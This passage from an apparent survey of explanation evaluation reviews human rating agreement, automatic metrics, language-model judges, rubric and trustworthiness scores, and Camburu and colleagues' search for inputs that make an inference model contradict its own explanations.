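Some of the disagreement between raters comes from the examples they rate. When three of the *e-ViL* researchers labelled the same 100 pairs of photographs and hypotheses, all of them chose the same label for only 54. People who disagree about the right answer are unlikely to agree on whether an explanation justifies it. In its usual form, Fleiss's kappa also treats "yes" and "weak yes" as a full disagreement, the same as "yes" and "no".

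Training the annotators can make a much larger difference. In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) first hired crowd workers to rate human-written explanations for informativeness and clarity. Agreement was only 0.139 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, even though the workers had long records and approval rates of at least 98%. They then hired graduate students, showed them examples of low, moderate and high quality, and kept only those who answered at least nine of ten test questions correctly. Seven trained annotators rated 300 explanations, and alpha was 0.721.

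Greater care presumably explains part of that increase. But the students had also learned the researchers' own idea of a good explanation, and the researchers hired only those who could reproduce it. The students' high agreement is good evidence that they applied one standard reliably, but weaker evidence that ordinary users without this training would judge the explanations the same way.

### Where metrics and ratings disagree

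Jang and colleagues scored the same models with both methods. WT5-base is a smaller relative of WT5-11B. NILE writes an explanation for each of the three possible labels before choosing one. CAGE is the model Rajani and colleagues built for CoS-E. The versions with "Know" in their names also receive facts from a knowledge base.

| Dataset | Model | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | e-ViL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
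| e-SNLI | WT5-base | 28.4 | 45.8 | 89.8 | 0.76 |
| e-SNLI | KnowWT5-base | 30.6 | 48.2 | 90.5 | 0.80 |
| e-SNLI | NILE | 22.3 | 41.7 | 90.0 | 0.80 |
| e-SNLI | KnowNILE | 22.4 | 42.0 | 90.1 | 0.82 |
| CoS-E | WT5-base | 7.3 | 25.0 | 86.3 | 0.55 |
| CoS-E | KnowWT5-base | 7.9 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 0.56 |
| CoS-E | CAGE | 3.0 | 9.7 | 85.1 | 0.43 |
| CoS-E | KnowCAGE | 3.0 | 9.8 | 85.1 | 0.44 |

On e-SNLI, WT5-base scores six BLEU points higher than NILE, but people found its explanations less convincing, rating them 0.76 against 0.80 for NILE's. The difference in ratings is small, and Jang and colleagues did not test it for significance, but they found that a gap of the same size between WT5-base and KnowWT5-base was statistically significant.

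The metrics sometimes agree with human ratings. All of them ranked WT5-base above CAGE on CoS-E, where the human ratings were far apart. They also reflected the improvement from WT5-base to KnowWT5-base on e-SNLI. They seem most useful for comparing versions of a single model, which tend to phrase explanations similarly, and least useful for comparing models that phrase them differently. However, eight rows are too few to establish this as a rule.

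BERTScore is the only metric in the table that ranks WT5-base and NILE in the same order as people do, but their scores differ by only 0.2 points. BERTScores in the table range from 85.1 to 90.5, and CAGE scores 85.1 despite sharing very few words with its references. A BERTScore near 90 means little unless we know what a bad explanation scores on the same dataset.

Neither comparison with human-written explanations nor ratings by people showed how consistent a model's explanations were. On CoS-E, WT5-base was rated better than CAGE but contradicted itself more often in Jang and colleagues' search for contradictions.

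### Three faults in current practice

Schuff, Adel and colleagues argue that these problems are general. They name three faults in the usual way of evaluating explanations: automatic scores have little connection with what users perceive, these scores merge several dimensions of quality into one number, and leaderboards rank systems by a single score.

Their evidence comes from HotpotQA, a public leaderboard for systems that answer questions from Wikipedia articles. The explanations there are sentences that a system selects as evidence, not text that it writes, so the results may not fully apply to NLEs. The researchers took ten systems from the leaderboard and added five artificial ones, some of which gave random answers or random evidence. They assigned five crowd workers to each system, and each worker rated 25 answers for correctness and how much the explanation helped. Workers also rated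 the system's usability and the mental effort of using it.

Most correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings were below 0.5. The system that returned the official answers and evidence came first on the automatic scores by construction, but seven real systems beat it on usability. Participants even rated a system that showed every sentence from all ten articles as slightly more usable than the official answers and evidence. With only five people per system, small differences in these ratings could be due to chance. But if users do prefer more context, then the people who built the dataset misjudged what users want, and every system that learned to imitate the official evidence has learned to show too little context.

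Schuff, Adel and colleagues recommend checking automatic scores against human ratings or behaviour before relying on them. A new task has too few systems for this check, so they accept a grace period in which researchers have to assume that the metric works. They also recommend repeating the check, because a metric can lose its validity once developers optimise for it. On HotpotQA, the correlation between the main leaderboard score and the human ratings fell over time and in some cases became negative. But the analysis covered only ten real systems over several years. The decline could also have occurred because later systems were closer together in quality, which would tend to lower the correlation even if nobody had exploited the metric.

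Not every paper follows this advice. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) introduces seven automatic metrics that measure how much an explanation reads as a connected account of causes, but acknowledges that it did not test them with large-scale human assessment.

The *e-ViL* results illustrate the second fault, merged dimensions. Annotators could also mark what was wrong with an explanation. The best model beat the runner-up by 5.7 points on the explanation score, and fewer of its explanations misdescribed the image (15.9% against 20.4%). But it failed to justify its answer about as often (25.0% against 24.2%). Someone who saw only the explanation score might conclude that the best model justified its answers better, although its advantage was mostly in describing images accurately.

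As a remedy, Schuff, Adel and colleagues propose doing as much human evaluation as possible, with several ratings, comments from participants and measures of behaviour such as time taken and accuracy on a task. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people preferred one of two decision aids but made better decisions with the other. Asking more questions may not be enough, though, because raters may form one general impression and repeat it under each heading. In the HotpotQA study, ratings of an explanation's usefulness, of how well it showed where the answer came from, and of the system's usability varied together, much as ratings of clarity and informativeness did in the study by Clinciu and colleagues.

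Ratings of this kind cannot measure faithfulness. As Schuff, Adel and colleagues point out, an explanation would be just as plausible if it came from a system that works differently, so its BLEU and e-ViL scores would not change.

For leaderboards, they suggest reporting several scores without averaging them and ranking systems by Pareto fronts. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Systems that no other system dominates share first place. Removing them and repeating the procedure gives second place, and so on. For the four e-SNLI models above, ranking by BLEU and the e-ViL score puts KnowWT5-base and KnowNILE joint first, since each leads on one score, and WT5-base and NILE joint second. This method doesn't require deciding how much weight to give BLEU relative to human ratings.

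The method distinguishes less clearly between systems as more scores are used, because almost any system will be best at something. When Schuff, Adel and colleagues applied it to six human measures on HotpotQA, eight of the 15 systems tied for first, including an artificial one that paired the official evidence with random answers. They recommend adding scores only when there are enough systems to compare, and they concede that a developer could get a system into the top group by optimising a single score. A user choosing from that group would still have to decide which scores matter for their purpose.

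## Ratings by language models

Researchers can replace human raters with a language model, often called a judge. They write a prompt with the rating instructions, the input, the answer and the explanation, and the judge returns a grade. The main attraction is the lower cost. Huang and colleagues paid their trained annotators $450 for 30 hours spent rating 300 explanations, while ChatGPT rated each explanation three times in a total of two hours for $2.

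### Setting up a judge

Trained annotators learn what counts as a good explanation from examples and feedback, but a language model acting as a judge has only its prompt. Huang and colleagues used a prompt that described the dataset, defined informativeness and clarity, and gave examples of high and low scores. They sent each request in a new session so that one rating could not influence the next, and averaged the three scores.

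In the doctoral dissertation *Diagnostic Evaluation of LLMs' Commonsense Reasoning Abilities*, Brassard (2025) compared several prompts on 3,500 explanations of answers to common-sense questions. Most models' ratings agreed best with people's when the prompt copied the human guidelines word for word.

Other changes to the prompt often alter the ratings, even when they should make no difference. When Brassard placed the question and explanation before the instructions, GPT-3.5 changed 45.8% of its overall ratings. Adding three invented criteria, such as whether the explanation has "quibberfluff", changed 16.2% of them. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers used the same judge and prompt.

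A prompt can also include a reference explanation, but neither Huang and colleagues nor Brassard supplied one. Their judge models had to rely on what they had learned in training to decide whether an explanation was true.

### Coarse and fine scales

Huang and colleagues tested a version of ChatGPT from May 2023, so their results are mainly of historical interest. They took 100 human-written explanations from each of three datasets: e-SNLI, LIAR-PLUS (which justifies verdicts on possibly false claims) and Latent Hatred (which explains why posts are implicitly hateful). ChatGPT and human annotators rated each explanation from 1 to 7, and the researchers then grouped the ratings into two or three levels. They used weighted F1 to measure agreement, which averages the F1 scores for each level and gives common levels more weight.

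The table shows their results averaged over both criteria and all three datasets. The right-hand column is calculated from their reported improvements over a baseline that always gives the most common rating.

| Scale | ChatGPT | Always the most common rating |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Three levels | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Seven levels | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The two-level scores are high, but a judge that called every explanation good would also have scored well, because most of them were good. On the hate-speech explanations, ChatGPT beat this baseline by 0.01 for informativeness and scored 0.01 below it for clarity.

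Agreement was still better on the coarser scales after allowing for this. ChatGPT closed about 63% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score with two levels, 47% with three and 32% with seven, so a one-point difference on its seven-point scale meant little.

Huang and colleagues also asked ChatGPT and the annotators which of two explanations was better, and checked the choices against the original ratings. The annotators did better on informativeness by 4.63 percentage points, and ChatGPT did better on clarity by 3.06 points. ChatGPT did poorly on informativeness when the two explanations had similar ratings, except on the LIAR-PLUS dataset.

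### Agreement on separate criteria

Brassard had five people rate every explanation on eight criteria. The table shows how well the raters agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha) and how strongly GPT-4o's ratings correlated with their majority vote (Spearman's rho).

| Criterion | Agreement among people | GPT-4o and the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer does the explanation support? | 0.87 | 0.84 |
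| Does it contrast the answers? | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Is it related to the question? | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Overall rating | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| How much new information does it give? | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Does it include unnecessary information? | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Are its facts correct? | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Is it well written? | 0.37 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o did best on criteria that leave little room for interpretation. It did worst on unnecessary information, which it found in 33% of explanations, while people found it in 17%. It also found more new information in explanations than people did, so its errors did not consistently favour either long or short explanations.

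Brassard then replaced one randomly chosen human rater with GPT-4o. Average agreement rose slightly, from 0.570 to 0.587, so GPT-4o was no more of an outlier than a typical person. Adding a model to a panel was less useful than adding another person. The combined ratings of two people and a model correlated at 0.83 with the five-person vote, compared with 0.89 for three people. This comparison favours people somewhat, because the three were among the five.

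A language model can agree closely with human ratings on average and still make serious errors. Brassard edited explanations to change one quality at a time and kept the pairs for which human ratings changed as intended. One edit turned a true statement about blowing out a candle into "Blowing air does not have the ability to extinguish a candle flame." Even with the full human guidelines, GPT-4 changed its rating of factual correctness for only 61% of such edits, although the sentences were short and the facts were common knowledge. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may catch more of these errors.

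Giving a judge more examples does not always improve its ratings. Brassard tried to make GPT-4o imitate individual raters by including up to 200 of their ratings in the prompt. One explanation ended, "Not cleaning causes dirty house. Work is used for dirty house." The most lenient rater gave it one star, but GPT-4o gave it five when prompted with 200 of that rater's ratings.

### A rubric of yes-or-no questions

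An overall rating leaves the judge to decide how much each quality matters. Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, instead split the decision into yes-or-no questions, modelled on the rubrics teachers use to mark essays. The rater works through three types of explanation in order:

1. A **commentary** states an action, such as choosing answer D, and a reason for it. If either is missing, the explanation has no type and the rating ends. To count as good, a commentary must be grammatical, well worded, cohesive, concise, appropriate and coherent. If it fails on any of these, it is a bad commentary and the rating ends.
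2. A **justification** also gives evidence. Without evidence, the explanation remains a good commentary. With evidence, it is a good justification if the evidence is plausible and a bad one if not.
3. An **argument** also tries to persuade, using emotional appeals or qualifying words. It is good if it makes the writer's stance clear.

For example, "The label is entailment because a dog is an animal" gives an answer and a reason. It is a good commentary if it passes the six quality checks and the rater counts none of it as separate evidence.

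The researchers collected about 26,000 explanations from seven people and six language models. The tasks were choosing the likeliest next sentence, identifying logical fallacies, answering reading comprehension questions and grading essays by learners of English. Two experts and GPT-4o used the rubric to rate 920 of the explanations. GPT-4o then rated another 4,140 alone.

GPT-4o had written some of the explanations it rated. Citing work by Panickssery and colleagues on models' bias towards their own outputs, the researchers had GPT-4o answer only the individual questions, not give a final verdict of good or bad. This probably limits the bias, but GPT-4o could still rate its own explanations too favourably on questions such as whether they are coherent.

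Agreement between the two experts was 0.86 on the type of explanation and 0.878 on the individual questions. With GPT-4o as the third rater, the figures were 0.841 and 0.86. The researchers designed this agreement measure for the rubric, so these figures are not comparable with the kappa and alpha values above. Language models tended to classify explanations as justifications, the most common type, so the researchers worried that the measure overstated agreement. Agreement was 0.476 on a second measure designed to correct for this.

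The raters judged few explanations to be bad. When a language model's commentary failed, a lack of conciseness was almost always a reason, while people's commentaries failed mostly on coherence. But the order of the questions affects this result. Six of the eight quality checks come in the first stage, and raters who find an explanation wordy are never asked whether its evidence is plausible. A wordy explanation with false evidence therefore counts as a bad commentary, a category that doesn't show the evidence was false.

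An explanation can also be rated good when its answer is wrong. The language models graded only 47.58% of the essays correctly, yet few of their explanations were rated bad, so many explanations of wrong grades presumably passed. The researchers deliberately kept wrong answers to study the explanations for them. But someone who uses the rubric to decide whether to accept an answer would need to check the answer separately.

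### Combining plausibility and faithfulness

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues left out faithfulness because it concerns a model's internal workings. In *LExT*, Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025) tried to include faithfulness in a single trustworthiness score, which they tested on medical questions. Their method uses a larger model, Llama 70B, to write questions and altered explanations, and also queries the model under test again.

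**Plausibility** (P) is the average of correctness and consistency. Correctness starts from the similarity between embeddings of the explanation and a reference. This alone is unreliable, since an empty explanation scored 0.31 and an irrelevant passage about computing scored 0.88. The researchers therefore multiply the similarity by a weight based on medical terms:

weight = (terms shared with the reference / terms in the explanation)^0.2.

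The weight is 0 if none of the terms match but already 0.63 if one in ten does, so it mainly removes text that is completely off topic. If term matching fails, Llama 70B writes a question that the explanation would answer, and a program compares it with the original question.

To measure consistency, the researchers ask a model the same question five times and three paraphrases of it once each. They calculate the variance in the explanations' similarity to the reference and subtract it from 1. This does not test whether the explanations contradict each other, and it barely penalises failures. If four explanations have a similarity of 0.87 and the fifth is gibberish with a similarity of 0.32, the score is still about 0.95. All six models scored between 0.96 and 1.00 for consistency, which made their plausibility scores look high. On one dataset, a model with a correctness score of only 0.33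 received 0.66 for plausibility.

**Faithfulness** (F) has three sub-scores in the description of the method:

- **Question answer generation (QAG):** Llama 70B writes questions based on the explanation. The model under test then says whether the explanation answers each one, and the score is the share of yes responses.
- **Counterfactual stability:** Llama 70B rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer. The model under test scores +1 if it switches to that answer, 0 if it gives no meaningful response and −1 if it keeps its original answer. The researchers rescale the result to between 0 and 1.
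- **Contextual faithfulness:** The model names five important keywords, and the researchers remove them all from the input. If it does not notice that it lacks information, it scores 0. Otherwise they remove the keywords one at a time, and the score is the share of cases in which it responds "Unknown".

The first sub-score, the QAG score, measures how much an explanation covers. It does not test whether the explanation is true or whether it influenced the model's answer. For example, the larger model might write three questions: "Is a dog an animal?", "Is a field outdoors?" and "Are the dogs in a field?" The explanation "A dog is an animal, and a field is outdoors" answers the first two but not the third, so its QAG score is 2/3, or 0.67. The explanation "A dog is not an animal, and a field is not outdoors" also scores 0.67, because it answers the same two questions, even though its answers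 are wrong.

The other two sub-scores do involve changing the model's input, but they can also reward the wrong behaviour. A model that accepts any explanation it is given gets the maximum score for counterfactual stability. Meditron, a medical model, scored 0.589 for contextual faithfulness on one dataset, which Shailya and colleagues attribute to its tendency to respond "Unknown" by default.

The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts:

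LExT = 2PF / (P + F).

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower score, so a model cannot make up for poor faithfulness with high plausibility. The researchers tested three medical models and three general ones on QPain, which covers pain treatment, and PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research.

| Model | QPain: P | QPain: F | QPain: LExT | PubMedQA: P | PubMedQA: F | PubMedQA: LExT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
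| Biomistral (medical) | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Meditron (medical) | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| MMed-Llama3 (medical) | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Llama3 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Gemma | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Phi3.5 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

Plausibility varies little, so differences in faithfulness mostly determine the ranking. In 11 of the 12 results, F equals the average of only counterfactual stability and contextual faithfulness, so the totals seem to leave out the QAG score. Including it would move MMed-Llama3 (about 0.55) ahead of Llama3 (about 0.52) on PubMedQA, which would weaken the paper's finding that general models outperform medically trained ones.

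### Scoring the style of an explanation

Language models can also help score text without giving a rating. The seven metrics in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* use perplexity to measure how an explanation is presented. Perplexity is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. One metric shuffles the sentences and measures how much perplexity rises, on the theory that order matters more in a story than in a list. Another is higher for text with varied word pairs and low perplexity. The other five measure how quickly the text becomes predictable as it goes on, adjusted for its variety of words or word pairs, or for its share of verbs, connectives or causal phrases.

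The paper includes a deliberately empty explanation with lines such as "the model works, and the final decision stands." Based on the figures given, this explanation scores 0.31 on the second metric, the same as the paper's example of a real narrative.

A well-written explanation can also be false. The paper includes explanations that several systems wrote for the same credit decision, all based on the same estimates of how each fact about the applicant affected the prediction. Two of them contradict each other on whether the applicant's young age raised or lowered the assessed risk. At least one must be wrong, but none of the seven metrics tests for this.

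### What a judge can learn from the text

A judge that sees only the input, the answer and the explanation cannot establish faithfulness, and neither can human raters. One model may rely on the mention of dogs and another on keywords, yet both may give the explanation "A dog is an animal". The judge then receives the same prompt in both cases and has no basis for grading them differently. A more capable judge would have the same problem, because the information it needs is not in the prompt.

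An explanation's text can sometimes provide evidence that it is unfaithful, as when it supports a different answer from the one the model gave. Brassard used GPT-4o to check 200 explanations by Pythia-12B, a small open model, for questions with two options. In 55 cases, the explanation supported the option the model had not chosen. One question was what might happen because a patient and a physician were close friends. Pythia chose a malpractice lawsuit, but explained that a friend would be more likely to disclose confidential information. GPT-4o rated this explanation four stars out of five.

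In 48 of the 55 cases, the model chose the wrong answer but explained the right one. Brassard suggests that the model may be more capable than its accuracy implies. GPT-4o may also have contributed to this pattern if it tended to interpret unclear explanations as supporting the correct answer. Brassard considers a match between answer and explanation necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, since the keyword model in the example above would pass this test.

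Defenders of model judges can reply that plausibility and factual correctness are also worth measuring, and that researchers can validate each criterion separately. Based on Brassard's figures, researchers could rely on GPT-4o to identify which answer an explanation supports, and have people decide whether it contains unnecessary information. GPT-4o could then apply the reliable criteria to more explanations than people could practically grade. Brassard graded explanations from seven sizes of Pythia and from several stages of training. The explanations improved as the models grew, even though the models' accuracy on the questions stayed close to chance.

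The reply is convincing for these narrower purposes, but a larger sample reduces only random error. A judge that misses 39% of false explanations will miss about the same share of a million. Researchers can correct for this if they know the share of false explanations that the judge catches (s) and the share of true ones that it wrongly flags (f). If it flags a share q of all explanations, the estimated share that are false is

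(q − f) / (s − f).

For example, if s is 0.61, f is 0.05 and the judge flags 20% of explanations, about 27% are actually false. Both rates must be measured on human-checked explanations similar to the ones being graded, because a judge that catches 61% of errors about candles may catch a very different share of errors about medicine.

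## How Camburu et al. search for inconsistent explanations

Camburu and colleagues designed an automatic search for cases where a model contradicts its own explanation when asked a slightly different question. A judge that grades explanations one at a time cannot detect these contradictions. The search starts from an explanation the model has already given, lists statements that would contradict it, and looks for a new input that makes the model produce one of them. Jang and colleagues, who knew of no other search of this kind in 2023, named it eIA (explanation Inconsistency Attack). Camburu calls it InconsistVerif in her thesis.

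### Two possible faults behind a contradiction

Camburu and colleagues call two explanations inconsistent if they give contradictory arguments about the inputs and answers they are supposed to explain. The answers may still be compatible. For instance, if the picture in the earlier husky example shows a poodle, the model is right that there is an animal and that there is no husky, but its explanations contradict each other.

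If two explanations are inconsistent, either at least one of them is unfaithful or the model's decision process is faulty, or both. If both explanations are faithful, the model relied on two contradictory statements, at least one of which must be false.

The pair doesn't show which fault is present, and Camburu adds in her thesis that both may be. With the picture of the poodle, at least three different processes could lead to the same outputs:

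| What the model did | Unfaithful explanation? | Faulty decision process? |
|---|---|---|
| It detected the dog when asked about an animal, but missed it when asked about a husky | No | Yes |
| It detected the dog both times, and answered "no" to the second question because the dog is not a husky | Yes | No |
| It never detected the dog, and answered "yes" to the first question because questions about animals usually have that answer | Yes | Yes |

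The answers are correct in every row, so checking them against an answer key would not help. Checking the explanations against the facts helps a little. In an example from Jang and colleagues, a self-driving car explains the same stop first by a red traffic light and then by a green one. A passenger can look at the light and see which explanation is false, but that explanation could still be faithful if the car misread the light while processing that question.

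Camburu and her co-authors did not investigate which fault caused the inconsistent pairs they found. Camburu leaves that question open, arguing that it makes sense to establish first whether a model can produce inconsistent explanations at all. She presents the search as a step towards verifying faithfulness, which is fair as long as readers don't take the number of inconsistencies as the number of unfaithful explanations.

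### Context parts and variable parts

"There is a dog in the image" and "There is no dog in the image" contradict each other only if they describe the same image. Camburu and colleagues therefore divide each input x into a context part, which the search keeps fixed, and a variable part, which it changes:

x = (x_c, x_v).

For questions about pictures, the context part is the picture and the variable part is the question. For natural language inference, the researchers used the premise as the context part and the hypothesis as the variable part. The search therefore compares only explanations about the same scene.

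Other explanations contradict each other whatever inputs led to them. For example, "A woman is a person" and "A woman is not a person" are both general claims that do not refer to a particular scene. For these contradictions, the search could leave the context part empty and change the whole input.

Most explanations in e-SNLI rest on general knowledge, as in "A dog is an animal", so the researchers could have changed the premises as well. They left this for future work, so their search never compares explanations for different premises. Suppose a model explains its answer for a premise about a park with "A dog is an animal" and its answer for a premise about a beach with "A dog is not an animal". The search would miss this contradiction unless it could also make the model contradict itself on one of those premises alone.

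### How the search works

Here, m is the model under test and e_m(x) is the explanation it generates for input x. The search has a training stage, followed by a loop over the test set.

1. Train a reverse explainer, a second model that takes the context part and an explanation and produces the variable part: RevExpl(x_c, e_m(x)) = x_v.
2. For each explanation e = e_m(x):
   - (a) Create a list I_e of statements that contradict e.
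   - (b) For each statement ê in the list, use the reverse explainer to generate a new variable part, x̂_v = RevExpl(x_c, ê).
   - (c) Give m the new input x̂ = (x_c, x̂_v) and record its explanation, e_m(x̂).
   - (d) Count an inconsistency if e_m(x̂) is identical to a statement in I_e.

In one inconsistency that Camburu et al. found, the premise is "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair", and the original hypothesis is "A guy is outside in the snow." The model labels this as entailment and explains, "Snowboarding is done outside." One statement that contradicts this explanation is "Snowboarding is not done outside." The reverse explainer takes this statement and the premise and generates the hypothesis "The guy is outside." Given the premise and this new hypothesis, the model answers contradiction and explains, "Snowboarding is not done outside." This explanation is on the list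 of contradictory statements, so the search counts an inconsistency.

Without the reverse explainer, the researchers would have had to try hypotheses more or less blindly. To find inputs on which a model breaks rules of logic, an earlier method by Minervini and Riedel generated and tested many small edits, such as replacing words with synonyms or deleting phrases. Camburu notes that this takes a lot of computation. The reverse explainer instead takes the desired explanation and directly generates a hypothesis that might lead the model to produce it.

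Camburu and colleagues gave the reverse explainer the same design as the model under test. On the test set, it reproduced the original hypothesis word for word 32.78% of the time. This is a strict measure, because many hypotheses can fit the same explanation. For a premise about a dog in a park, "A dog is an animal" could explain "An animal is in the park" or "There is an animal outside", but only the original hypothesis would count as correct.

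The reverse explainer doesn't have to recover a particular hypothesis either, because any hypothesis that makes the model contradict itself works. A poor guess may cause the search to miss an inconsistency, but it cannot create a false one on its own, because the model under test still has to write one of the contradictory statements.

Exact matching in step (d) also causes the search to miss contradictions that are worded differently from those on the list. If the model had explained its second answer with "People do not snowboard outdoors", the search would not have counted it, because that sentence was not on the list. The researchers suggest training another model to recognise contradictory pairs. That model would catch paraphrases, but it would also make mistakes, and someone would have to measure how often. An exact match has the advantage that anyone can verify it.

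The search compares the new explanation with every statement on the list, not only the one that produced the new hypothesis. An awkward statement can therefore still be useful if its hypothesis causes the model to write a better-formed statement from the same list.

### Creating contradictory statements

Step (a) depends most on the researchers' knowledge of the task. Camburu and colleagues used two methods to create contradictory statements from an explanation.

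Camburu et al. first removed any "not" or "n't" from the explanation, so "A family is not a group of people" became "A family is a group of people". If there were several negations, they removed one at a time, producing a separate statement for each. They did not add negations to explanations that had none, since this could produce ungrammatical sentences.

The other method, template swapping, uses the way people wrote the e-SNLI explanations. Nobody told the annotators to follow set phrases, but they often did. They tended to explain entailment with "X implies Y", neutral pairs with "Just because X, doesn't mean Y", and contradictions with "One cannot X and Y simultaneously". The researchers read through the dataset and listed the most common patterns for each label by hand. Counting minor variants such as "is" and "are" together, the list contains 28:

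| Label | Number of templates | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 13 | "X is a type of Y", "X implies Y", "X must be Y", "X is Y" |
| Neutral | 6 | "not all X are Y", "X is not necessarily Y", "X does not imply Y" |
| Contradiction | 9 | "X is not Y", "X is the opposite of Y", "X and Y are different" |

When an explanation fits a template for one label, the program extracts X and Y and inserts them into the templates for the other two labels. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" gives X = "eat" and Y = "sleep", which become "Eat implies sleep" in an entailment template.

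The researchers' full example starts from the premise "A dog is in the park" and the hypothesis "An animal is in the park". The explanation is "Dog is a type of animal", which fits the entailment template "X is a type of Y" with X = "dog" and Y = "animal". Inserting these words into the neutral templates gives six statements, here with one variant of each:

- not all dog are animal
- not every dog is animal
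- just because dog does not mean animal
- dog is not necessarily animal
- dog does not have to be animal
- dog does not imply animal

The contradiction templates give nine more:

- cannot be dog and animal at the same time
- cannot be dog and at the same time animal
- dog is not the same as animal
- is either dog or animal
- dog is not animal
- dog is the opposite of animal
- cannot be dog if animal
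- dog is different than animal
- dog and animal are different

Some contradiction templates have an optional slot for extra words, such as a subject before "cannot be". The program leaves this slot empty because it cannot determine what to put there. It produces 63 statements from this one explanation, counting every variant, such as "is" or "are" and "cannot" or "can not".

Many of the statements are ungrammatical. The model is unlikely ever to write "is either dog or animal", for example. The researchers found that this did less harm than one might expect. The reverse explainer had learned to generate hypotheses from examples written by people, so it usually produced a sensible one even from a badly formed statement.

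More seriously, some of the statements do not contradict the original explanation. A dog is a type of animal, but it is also true that "dog" is not the same as "animal", that a dog is different from an animal in general, and that "dog" and "animal" are different. These three items account for seven of the 63 statements. If the model wrote any of them, the search would count an inconsistency where there was none, at least on a literal reading.

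Swapping templates doesn't guarantee an inconsistency, though Camburu and colleagues argue that it should create one automatically because no two labels can both be correct. Labels exclude each other only when they apply to the same premise and hypothesis, and the search changes the hypothesis. The argument also assumes that each kind of explanation belongs to one label. In the e-SNLI paper, Camburu and colleagues had pointed out that "A woman is a person" can support two labels. Given the premise "A woman is in the park", it explains both why "A person is in the park" is an entailment and why "There is no person in the park" is a contradiction. They considered such cases uncommon in e-SNLI. Still, whether two explanations contradict each other depends on what they claim about X and Y, which the label each template usually goes with indicates only roughly.

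The templates are also specific to one dataset. Jang and colleagues object that compiling an exhaustive set for each new dataset would take substantial human effort. They also point out that the method misses other kinds of contradiction, such as those made by replacing a word with its opposite.

Camburu and colleagues discussed using opposites for other tasks but did not try it. In explanations from a self-driving car, for example, a program could change the colour of a traffic light or turn an empty road into a crowded one. A program could also create contradictory statements by swapping the reasons for opposite recommendations. If a system tells a user that one film is a bad choice "because it is a horror movie" and then recommends another film to the same user "because it is a horror movie", the two reasons imply opposite tastes. The researchers thought adapting this step to each task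 would take little work compared with the benefit of a coherent system. They also suggested collecting contradictory explanations from crowd workers and training a network to generate them, which would remove the need for templates.

### Exact sentences and unrestricted inputs

The search is a type of adversarial attack, meaning it looks for inputs that cause a model to behave badly. It differs from most attacks on language systems in the output it tries to get from the model and the inputs it allows.

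To produce a contradiction, the search has to make the model write an entire sentence, with the right words in the right order. Most earlier attacks on models that generate text tried only to get certain words into the output, which is not enough. "A dog is not an animal" contradicts "A dog is an animal", but "Not every animal is a dog" doesn't, even though it also contains "not", "animal" and "dog".

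Getting a model to generate an exact explanation is much harder than getting it to include a few chosen words. Camburu et al. cite an attack on summarisation models by Cheng et al. that succeeded 99% of the time when it had to insert one chosen word, but only 37% of the time with three. Those words could appear anywhere in the summary, whereas "A dog is not an animal" requires six words in a fixed order.

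Camburu et al. believed they were the first to attack such models by trying to make them produce complete target sentences. He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, had already searched for inputs that would make chatbots respond with whole sentences from a list of malicious ones. However, they mostly counted a success when the model gave the sentence a high probability, whether or not it produced the sentence. Camburu et al. instead derived their target sentences from the model's own earlier explanation.

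Camburu et al. can choose inputs more freely than most attacks allow. An attack on a model's labels usually changes the input only slightly, or paraphrases it, so that the correct label stays the same and any change in the model's answer must be a mistake. In the search for contradictions, the new hypothesis can be completely different from the original as long as the premise stays the same, because if two explanations of the same scene contradict each other, something has gone wrong whatever the correct labels are.

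The new input should still be realistic, since a contradiction caused by a nonsensical hypothesis is weak evidence of how the model behaves in practice. Camburu explains in her thesis that the search doesn't directly enforce this. She expects the hypotheses to be mostly realistic because the reverse explainer learned from realistic data, but the researchers still had to check the results by hand.

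### Results on the 2018 model

Camburu and colleagues tested the explanation-first e-SNLI model with attention, which at the time produced the best explanations on the e-SNLI dataset. The model is built from LSTMs, an older type of neural network that processes a sentence one word at a time. One part of the model reads the premise and hypothesis and writes an explanation. A separate network then chooses the label from the explanation alone, with 96.83% accuracy in testing.

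Camburu et al. ran the search on the whole SNLI test set. They could create contradictory statements for almost every explanation, probably because so many sentences have the form "X is Y".

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Instances in the test set | 9,824 |
| Discarded because the explanation had no negation and fitted no template | 2.6% |
| Contradictory pairs found | 1,044 |
| Distinct pairs after removing duplicates | 540 |
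| Realistic hypotheses in a random sample of 100 distinct pairs | 82 |
| Estimated distinct pairs with realistic hypotheses (0.82 × 540) | about 443 |
| Estimated pairs divided by instances (443 / 9,824) | 4.51% |

The search found 1,044 inputs that make the model contradict itself, but these produced only 540 distinct pairs of explanations because several hypotheses often led to the same pair. Each distinct pair came from 1.93 hypotheses on average. The count of 540 is better for judging how many different contradictions the model can produce.

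Besides the snowboarding example, the pairs that the researchers published include these two:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Model's label | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man talks to two guards as he holds a drink. | Original: The prisoner is talking to two guards in the prison cafeteria. | Neutral | The man is not necessarily a prisoner. |
| | Generated: A prisoner talks to two guards. | Entailment | A man is a prisoner. |
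| A family walking with a soldier. | Original: A group of people strolling. | Entailment | A family is a group of people. |
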